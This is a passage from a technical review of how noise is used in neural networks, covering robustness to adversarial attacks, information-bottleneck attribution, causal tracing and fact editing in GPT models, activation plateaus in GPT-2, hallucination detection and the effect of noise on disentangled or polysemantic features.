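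Noise shaped by one attack also helped against other attacks, and the three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same results. More surprisingly, noise shaped by images with random Gaussian static worked about as well as noise shaped by attacks. Against AutoPGD, static-shaped noise gave 69% at ε = 0.04, compared with 72% for attack-shaped noise, and 33% compared with 25% at ε = 0.18. The benefit therefore does not require adversarial images. This may be because both static and attacks reveal the directions in which the early layers amplify small changes, but the experiments do not test this.

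How much correlations in the noise helped also depended on the layer. Against AutoPGD at ε = 0.1, full noise in the second layer gave 54%, diagonal noise 37% and identity noise 26%. In the first layer, diagonal noise was best at 56%, while full and identity noise gave about 50%. Noise worked less well in the fully connected layers near the output than in the convolutional layers.

Strong noise worked best against gradient-based attacks, but weaker noise was better against blur. At moderate blur, using a quarter of the variance raised accuracy from 64% to 70%. More noise always reduced accuracy on clean images. Preble and colleagues take this loss as a sign that their noise does not yet have the ideal shape, which would barely disturb the directions that separate the classes.

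They repeated the attack experiments on a small vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. At the best noise level for each attack strength, full noise again brought a significant improvement, but each setting had only four runs. They did not test natural shifts or transfer on this network. The results are even harder to extend to language models, because an attacker can change a pixel by 0.03 but can only change a word by replacing it with a different one.

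## Can noise at inference show which activations matter?

Researchers have also added noise in trained networks to find which parts of an image a classifier relies on and in which layers a language model recalls a fact. If the output changes little, it does not depend much on the exact values of the noisy activations. A larger change is harder to interpret, because the noise may have destroyed information needed for the output or produced activations that the later layers cannot process correctly.

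### Scoring an image in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, turned the bottleneck into an attribution method, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. They keep a trained classifier's weights fixed and insert a noisy layer partway through. Each activation T becomes

T′ = λT + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance that this activation has across images. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise.

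For each image, a search adjusts the values of λ to minimise the cross-entropy plus β times an information cost. This is the variational loss again, except that the network no longer learns. If an activation lies r standard deviations from its mean, its cost in nats is

½[λ²r² + (1 − λ)² − 1] − ln(1 − λ).

Adding up the information at each position and enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a heatmap in bits per pixel. In one photograph, the values are up to 3 bits per pixel on the monkeys' faces and almost zero on a tree. The search takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each, so one heatmap requires 100 runs of the network. A faster version trains a second network to predict λ from the activations.

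As in the variational bottleneck, the score averaged over images is only an upper bound on the mutual information, here between T and T′. For a single image, it measures how much of the signal the search let through, not how much that signal affected the answer. At λ = 0.5, an activation two standard deviations from its mean scores 1.2 bits and one exactly at its mean scores 0.5 bits, regardless of how later layers use them. The scores also depend on β, since a smaller β lets more bits through. Comparing scores across images or models requires at least the same β and a comparable layer, although Schulz and colleagues regard bits as an absolute scale for such comparisons.

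A score of zero has a clearer meaning. If a region passes no information and the network still gives the right answer, the answer does not require that region's activations. But Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. In a photograph of two dogs, the search may replace one dog with noise even though the original network used both. The guarantee also applies only to activations. Each activation in a middle layer responds to a patch of the image, so pixels in a zero-scored region can still affect high-scoring activations nearby.

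The tests used VGG-16 and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet. In the box test, a human-drawn box marks the object. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. The degradation test covers the image tile by tile, once in order from the highest-scoring tile to the lowest and once in reverse. Its score is the area between the two resulting curves of the network's confidence. The table gives results for tiles of 14 × 14 pixels.

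| Method | Box, ResNet | Box, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet | Degradation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Covering patches and measuring the drop | 0.341 | 0.358 | 0.231 | 0.404 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (gradients and late activations) | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| Bottleneck, second network predicts λ | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Bottleneck, search for each image | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |

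The per-image search had the best score on the box test by a wide margin, but a heatmap can score well on that test by highlighting the object, whether or not the network used it. A classifier might, in an example from Schulz and colleagues, recognise a locomotive by its tracks. The degradation test comes closer to measuring what the network uses, and there the search had little or no advantage, even though Schulz and colleagues had tuned their settings on that test.

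The method also passed a check that some other methods failed. When Schulz and colleagues randomized the weights in the network's last layer, the method's heatmaps changed considerably. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar even when much of the network was random, so they cannot faithfully explain what the network had learned.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

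*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used noise to look for facts inside GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. In such a model, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers. At each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone.

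Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter records every vector.
2. In the corrupted run, Gaussian noise on the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", makes the model likely to give a wrong answer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
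3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the experimenter puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the later layers compute from it.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures the effect of restoring the vector. Repeating the third run for each token and layer shows where restoring a clean vector helps recover the answer.

Over 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. As expected, restoring the vector at the prompt's last token in the final layers had a strong effect, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The new finding was that restoration also had a strong effect at an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 lost percentage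 points (an appendix gives averages that imply 6.5). At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring clean vectors. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which implies that these vectors act through later MLPs. Freezing attention in the same way caused no such change. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they inserted a false fact by changing the weights of one middle-layer MLP, a method they named ROME. The model then gave the false answer to rephrased prompts too.

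Some cases differ from the average. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The overall pattern also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

### Replacing words instead of adding noise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment, but instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", so the corrupted prompt was still ordinary text. On 145 pairs of prompts, the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave a sharper peak.

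They also studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible (each attention layer contains several heads, which gather information from different tokens). Adding noise and replacing words picked out different subsets of these heads. With noise, one head seemed to make the model worse at the task, although earlier evidence showed that it helps.

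On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Word replacement preserved the original pattern with the names exchanged. Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. From these results, Zhang and Nanda infer that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing information, though they call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

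Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Noise disrupts everything about the subject, whereas replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European capital. Restoring a clean vector after word replacement can therefore show only where the model handles the differences between the two landmarks.

The number of layers restored together also affects the result. Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs in runs of ten layers because restoring a single layer usually had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several layers at once gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects from restoring each layer separately. The layers may work together, but a high peak would then reflect the whole group and would not locate the recall in any one layer.

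### Does the location predict where to edit?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J by comparing, for each fact, the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer.

The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points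 to the explained variance. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task used in tracing.

This result undermines the use of editing to confirm what tracing finds. If edits succeed almost as well where tracing finds little, a successful edit in a middle MLP is weak evidence that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. They still think tracing shows where a model's representations carry factual information, and they note that ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. But they object to inferring where to intervene from where the information is.

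### How far a random push moves a feature

Noise can also test how sensitive a model is to its activations in general, but the results are easy to misread because activation vectors have many dimensions. A vector in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. If each coordinate receives independent noise εᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average squared length of the noise is 768s², so its length is about √768 × s ≈ 28s. Suppose the model represents some property of the text along a direction f of length 1. The noise moves the vector along f by Σ fᵢεᵢ, which has variance s²Σ fᵢ² = s², so the movement along f is only about s.

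Lee and Heimersheim (2024) report in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that two activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 are 82 apart on average. Random noise of that length has s ≈ 2.9, so it moves any one feature by about 3, whereas a change of the same length along the feature's direction moves it by 82. A model can therefore be robust to large random changes and still be very sensitive to each of its features, just as an image classifier can be robust to random changes to an image but sensitive to adversarial ones.

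Dilution alone does not explain the resistance. If the output responded in proportion to the size of the perturbation, it would change slowly but steadily from the start. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, instead expected a plateau, where small perturbations have almost no effect, and greater sensitivity along the directions of real features. Lee and Heimersheim found that the change in output starts with a plateau and then rises roughly in a straight line.

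*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same phenomenon in terms of regions where the output hardly changes. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and with model size. Moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's usually crosses one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off along the way. *Activation plateaus* (2025) observes that such regions raise questions about the idea that models represent properties on a continuous scale, and that they could affect attempts to steer models by adding vectors to their activations.

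### Choosing a fair comparison

To claim that a direction is special, one must choose an ordinary direction to compare it with. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a push towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output more than a push towards a random vector with matching statistics. Lee and Heimersheim identified a flaw in this comparison. A push from x₁ towards x₂ has the direction x₂ − x₁, so it also subtracts part of the original activation. When they used the difference between two other activations instead, the real and the matched random directions had nearly the same effect. Both had more effect than completely random directions, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

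The same correction changed an earlier result about sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random push of the same length, which suggested that the autoencoders were losing something important. When the random pushes instead followed the natural variation of activations, they were about as harmful as the reconstruction errors at layer 6, though the agreement was less close at other layers.

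The errors are still not random noise. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, all the dictionary directions had more effect than completely random ones, but some had less effect than the fairer baseline and others had more. Directions had more effect when they came from autoencoders that use fewer directions per activation.

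Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a comparison that does not depend on how sensitive each direction is. They measured how far they had to push an activation in each of two directions to leave the plateau, and then how far they had to push it in mixtures of the two. If d₁ and d₂ are the separate distances, and a₁ and a₂ are the parts of a mixed push that just leaves the plateau, they fit

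(a₁/d₁)^p + (a₂/d₂)^p = 1.

At p = 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions. At p above 2, mixtures are less effective, as if the model responded to the individual directions and not just to the overall size of the push. These are the average values for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between concepts (such as "he" and "she") | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
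| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Chosen to maximise the effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Completely random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrast directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. Differences between random texts are the most demanding baseline because they come from real activations and lack only a shared concept.

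The effect is consistent but small. If d₁ and d₂ are equal, p = 2.3 means that a step along an even mixture of the two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a step along either one alone. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and fell towards 2 as the tested directions turned away from them. The values for language models may be too low, then, because the tested directions are only approximately right.

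Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret values of p above 2 as a sign of error correction. Many researchers think language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which would make the features overlap and interfere. Such a model would need to suppress faint activity along many features while responding to strong activity along one. At p = 2, the response cannot single out more directions than the vector has dimensions. But preliminary searches for directions with high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not regard p > 2 as sufficient to identify a feature. They also acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause, such as a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where normal ones lie.

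### Activations outside the normal range

All these methods share the weakness that noisy activations may be unlike anything the network produces on real inputs. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 in 50 directions and 0.5 in the other 718. Two activations are then typically about 102 apart. Noise with s = 1 has a length of only 28, but it more than doubles the usual spread in all 718 low-variance directions at once, which never happens in real activations. If the output then changes, it may be because later layers handle unfamiliar vectors poorly rather than because they use the low-variance directions to represent anything.

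In causal tracing, the noise may do more to stop the model from using information than to remove it. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, so two tokens are typically about √(2 × 1,600) ≈ 57 single-coordinate standard deviations apart. The noise moves an embedding only about 3 standard deviations along the line between them. A program with a table of all the embeddings could therefore still identify most of the subject's tokens. The model loses the answer because its layers cannot use the noisy vector, which fits Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that the noise breaks the mechanism.

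One reply is to make the noise resemble real activations. Meng and colleagues tried noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings and found effects that were smaller but still large enough for tracing. This makes it less likely that their result depends on one form of noise. But an embedding plus such noise is not the embedding of any word. Schulz and colleagues match the mean and variance of each activation, but their noise lacks the usual correlations between activations. Mixing the noise with an activation also lowers the variance, by half when λ is fixed at 0.5.

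*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations, built from autoencoder directions to resemble real ones, lacked the plateaus around real activations, where small changes have little effect. Matching the statistics of GPT-2's features may therefore not be enough to reproduce this resistance to small changes.

Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement whenever a suitable word exists, because ordinary text produces ordinary activations. This solves the problem for the corrupted run, but the restored run still combines a vector from one text with vectors from another, and any single text might not produce that combination. Zhang and Nanda acknowledge that the objection also applies to any other method that feeds unusual values into a network, including setting activations to zero.

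Comparisons between perturbations are more reliable than claims about a single perturbation. If two perturbations are equally unnatural but only one changes the output, unnaturalness alone cannot explain the difference. Using differences between random texts as a baseline provides such a comparison, but measuring how much noise a network tolerates does not.

### Noise as a sign of uncertainty

Noise can also help flag unreliable answers, though it doesn't explain where they come from. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) uses it to detect hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model states fluently. The usual approach samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Its randomness comes only from the last step, where the model picks each token according to its predicted probabilities. The paper also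 adds noise to the intermediate activations, so that each answer comes from a slightly different version of the model.

The two sources of randomness reveal different kinds of uncertainty. A question may have several acceptable answers, so that even a well-trained model's answers will vary, or the model may have had too little training data to determine one answer. Suppose that, for a question about a date, each noisy version of the model gives one date a probability of 95% and another 5%, with 1912 more likely in half the versions and 1921 in the other half. The uncertainty within each version is only 0.29 bits. Averaged over all the versions, the two dates are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The difference of 0.71 bits is the mutual information between the answer and the noise, and sampling repeatedly from any one version would not reveal it.

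The paper reports better detection with both sources of randomness than with sampling alone. It describes the noisy versions as samples from a Bayesian ensemble, a collection of models that are all plausible given the training data. This is a strong claim, because the experimenter chooses the size of the noise, whereas the spread of a real ensemble would depend on how much the data leave uncertain. The approach may also miss a false date that a model learned from many repeated examples, because the answer can be too stable for the noise to change.

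The objection that noise creates activations the model would never produce matters less when the noise is used to warn of wrong answers. The warning signal only needs to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and researchers can check this on questions with known answers.

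## Does training with noise make features easier to interpret?

Researchers can add noise to a finished network to test what its activations do. Adding it during training can also change how the network arranges its features. Ideally, each neuron would represent one feature, so a researcher could understand the network by examining its neurons one at a time. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby dismissed the meaning of single neurons, but several later papers argue that noise or an information penalty can give neurons a clear role.

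### Noise that looks the same from every angle

Suppose two neurons must carry two features, a and b. The legible arrangement is T = (a, b). Turning it by 45° gives

T′ = ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2),

in which each neuron responds to both features. Now add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each neuron. In the first arrangement, the first neuron gives a + ε₁. In the second, adding the two neurons and dividing by √2 gives a + (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2, and this noise also has variance σ². The same holds for b. The next layer can undo the turn with its weights, so both networks predict equally well, and T and T′ carry the same information.

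This works in any number of dimensions, because the probability density of such noise depends only on the length of the noise vector, not its direction. Equal, independent Gaussian noise therefore can't favour one feature per neuron unless something else distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions.

A nonlinear function applied to each neuron can break the symmetry. For example, the inputs a = 1, b = 2 and a = 0.5, b = 2.5 both become (0, 2.12) after the turn and a ReLU, so they can no longer be told apart. In the legible arrangement, they stay distinct. Unequal noise also breaks the symmetry. With σ = 0.1 on the first neuron and σ = 1 on the second, the noise variance is 0.01 on a and 1 on b in the legible arrangement, but about 0.5 on both in the turned one. The legible arrangement is therefore better if a matters much more than b.

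Dropout breaks the symmetry too, but it can favour mixing. Suppose a has variance 4, b has variance 1, and training drops one of the two neurons at random. In the legible arrangement, the network loses all of a or all of b, and the average squared error is 2.5. In the turned arrangement, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.6, so the next layer can partly reconstruct the missing one, which reduces the error to 1.6.

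### Less information and separate factors

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a theoretical reason to expect noise to help. They define a nuisance as a variable n that affects the input but carries no information about the label. If T keeps all the label information in X, then

I(T;n) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

In the eight-pattern example, the first bit is the label and the other two are nuisances. If a layer keeps the full pattern, those two bits are its entire surplus. A layer with no surplus contains no information about any nuisance. Noise between layers limits the information that passes through, which pushes the network towards discarding nuisances, as long as the label information is kept.

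This argument concerns which features a layer keeps, not how its neurons share them. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that any one-to-one recoding preserves the properties they want, and they add a further criterion. A representation is disentangled if its total correlation,

D[P(t) ‖ P(t₁)P(t₂)…P(t_d)],

is zero, which means that the d neurons are statistically independent. They argue that the information a network's weights hold about the training data limits this quantity, so that restricting that information, for instance with noise on the weights, also encourages independence.

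Independent neurons can still be hard to interpret. For example, three neurons could encode three independent fair coin flips as the first flip, whether the first and second differ, and whether the second and third differ. The neurons' values are also independent and fair, so their total correlation is zero, and they preserve all the information. But two of them describe combinations of the original flips.

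### How β-VAE aligns its units

The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder whose information penalty is multiplied by β. It became known for units with recognisable meanings, such as one that changes only the direction a pictured face is turned. The ideal form of the training objective can't explain this, because it doesn't change when the representation is rotated. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the units' alignment with these meanings to the use of independent noise with a separate level for each unit, as in the variational bottleneck. This implementation choice probably had a different purpose.

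Their example has two units, x and y, and a decoder with three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The noise adds an average squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σ_x² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ_y² = 50σ_x² + 3σ_y².

Rotating the representation by 45° and adjusting the decoder to compensate changes the error to 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y². With σ = 0.1 on both units, the error is 0.53 with or without the rotation, as the symmetry argument predicts.

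In a β-VAE, however, training can adjust each σ. For small noise, the penalty on a unit's precision grows with −ln σ, so fixing the total penalty fixes the product σ_xσ_y. If that product stays at 0.01, the lowest possible error is 0.245 before the turn and 0.524 after it. Before the turn, training can make x precise and let y be noisy, because y hardly affects the output. After the turn, both units matter, so making one more precise and the other noisier does little to reduce the error. The best angle gives an error of 0.23 and puts the two units' effects on the output at right angles.

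Rolínek and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear decoders, looking at small changes around each input. The solution resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. For the proof, they hold reconstruction quality fixed and assume that every unit is either precise or pure noise. Their networks were close to this state for at least 90% of training.

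They also trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated between units, which restores the symmetry. The table gives disentanglement scores from 0 to 1 on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, and on two artificial datasets. The score is high when one unit carries much more information about a factor than any other unit does.

| Autoencoder | dSprites | Artificial, linear | Artificial, nonlinear |
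|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| β-VAE, correlated noise allowed | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE, independent noise per unit | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The network in the middle row had noise and an information penalty, but it did little or no better than an autoencoder with neither. The alignment therefore came from the independent noise on each unit, not from compression as such. Even the best score on dSprites is low, and it varied considerably between runs.

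Principal directions are also not necessarily meaningful. If two factors affect the output equally strongly and at right angles, every rotation gives the same error, so the noise does not favor the rotation in which each unit follows one factor.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a more general limit. If independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to recode them so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors have exactly the same distribution. Both sets of factors generate the same data, so a method that uses only the data can't determine which set is right.

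Rotating two independent standard normal factors by any angle leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 can be mixed in a similar way by converting each to a standard normal value, rotating the pair by 45°, and converting back. This turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82) and (0.9, 0.6) into (0.77, 0.86). Changing one original factor changes both new ones, but the new pairs are still spread evenly over the square.

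The theorem is compatible with the success of β-VAE because it rules out only a method that works for all data. A method can still work when its assumptions fit the data, and the preference for principal directions is one such assumption. Locatello and colleagues needed datasets with known factors to test whether it fits.

Locatello et al. trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the penalty affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures of disentanglement do not always agree with one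 another.

They found that stronger penalties generally made the noisy activations less correlated but made the means, which people usually take as the representation, more correlated. Noise can hide a correlation without removing it. If the means of two units have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, adding independent noise of variance 3 to each unit lowers the correlation of their activations to 0.15, but it returns to 0.6 when the noise is switched off.

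### Neurons that respond to several features

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this when features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs). Rotation alone also produces polysemantic neurons, as the 45° turn did with two features and two neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists redundancy caused by training noise as a third possible cause and notes that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

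*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) reports that regularisation and neural noise can each cause polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. An earlier report from the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyses regularisation in a toy autoencoder without noise. Each input contains exactly one of n features, and the m hidden neurons have an L1 penalty, which pushes every activation towards zero with equal strength. A feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. The pull to represent it is proportional to each weight, so large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero, usually until only one neuron represents the feature.

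Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, and the sharing does no harm, because a ReLU at the output turns the unwanted −1 into 0. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

n(n − 1)/4m.

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of neurons shared between features is 2.5. The experiments followed this trend. Widening the layer is an inefficient way to eliminate sharing, since the number of neurons has to approach the square of the number of features before the sharing disappears.

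Gaussian noise on the hidden neurons of such a network would favor sharing neurons, as well as preserve sharing that arose by accident. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and only the first feature is present. The noise gives the first output an average squared error of σ² and the second an error of σ²/2, because the ReLU lets through only the positive half of the noise. If the features instead share a neuron with opposite signs, the second output receives about −1 plus noise, which the ReLU turns into 0 when σ is small. Sharing therefore reduces the total error from 1.5σ² to σ². This calculation assumes that the two features never occur together and that the output neurons have no bias terms. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* questioned the first assumption in the original result too, predicting that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features often appeared in the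 same input.

The report also proposes, but does not test, a way to use noise to reduce polysemanticity. One would duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train further in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

### Noise that makes neurons specialise

Noise can push hidden neurons with a ReLU to specialise. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from noisy copies. The noise was Gaussian, independent and of equal variance across input dimensions, so it favoured no direction. As they increased the noise, fewer neurons responded to any one image, though no neuron stopped responding to all images. Many neurons became edge detectors like those in the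 visual cortex.

This happens because the ReLU passes nothing to the later layer when a neuron's sum is negative. If the sum is three standard deviations of the noise below zero, noise switches the neuron on only about once in 740 tries, compared with half the time at a sum of zero. Training therefore makes each neuron's bias negative, so that the neuron stays off unless its input strongly matches its weights. Neurons with similar weights also pick up the same noise, and their errors add up, so training makes their weights less similar.

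Training with the slope penalty instead of noise did not produce this sparsity, since the small-noise expansion leaves out the effect of noise at a ReLU's threshold. The sparsity remained when Bricken and colleagues switched the noise off after pretraining, which makes it easier to interpret the network as it runs, and final performance fell only at the highest noise levels. But a neuron that is seldom active can still respond to several unrelated things, and Bricken and colleagues only suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity.

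### The cost of sharing neurons

When features share neurons, each one interferes with the others, and noise adds to the interference. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) gives a formula for networks that add up M items, each with a random code across N neurons, and then retrieve one of them. With noise of variance σ² at retrieval, on a scale where each stored item adds interference of about 1, the strength of the signal relative to the disturbance is

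s = √(N / (M + σ²)).

With N = 1,000 and σ² = 10, noise lowers s from 10 to 7.1 for 10 items, but only from 3.16 to 3.02 for 100 items, because interference already dominates there. If noise enters the activations each time the network stores an item, it accumulates, and M + σ² becomes M(1 + σ²). For 100 items, s then falls to 0.95. Noise can therefore make sharing slightly worse or make it impractical, depending on when it enters. These figures assume random codes, and a trained network can arrange its features to interfere less.

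*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compared features with and without superposition in the toy model of superposition. Without noise, features in superposition performed better because the network could represent more of them. Features without superposition performed better when the inputs had Gaussian noise or when 90% of the training labels were random. Neither test added noise to the activations.

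Less superposition can also mean fewer features instead of clearer ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes toy models use less superposition and drop more features. Dropout seems to have a similar effect. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), small networks learned three parity tasks with hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons, and dropout cut the estimated number of features by up to 50%. The paper cites Marshall and Kirchner's earlier finding that dropout makes neurons polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them, much as in the two-neuron example. It proposes that these backup copies use up capacity, so the network gives up less important features. Wider networks lost fewer features, which fits this explanation. Counting only features per layer would therefore make the network look simpler, even though its individual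 neurons had become harder to interpret.

### Beyond toy models

Nearly all the evidence on noise and polysemantic neurons comes from toy models or small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that its results about learning dynamics are much less likely to carry over to real networks than its finding that superposition exists. That warning applies to the account of accidental sharing, which depends on how weights compete during training.

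Tests of this question in language models trained with noise are hard to find. The nearest work adds noise to sparse autoencoders. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines a design that keeps only the few units with the largest values, samples those values with noise, and adds the β-weighted penalty of a β-VAE. It cites a related hybrid, VAEase, whose developers report sparser representations than either method it combines gives at equal capacity. Even clear features in such an autoencoder would not make the language model's own neurons easier to interpret, because the noise is added only after the language model has been trained.

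Sparser features do not necessarily mix fewer concepts, either. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows, under toy assumptions, that a sparse autoencoder can lower its reconstruction error by merging concepts that often occur together. When the number of active units is limited, using one unit for "beach and sea" instead of two leaves another free to represent something else. The paper also derives a condition that any good measure of polysemanticity must meet when the true concepts are unknown, and most widely used measures fail it. Comparing language models trained with and without noise would therefore require a better measure.
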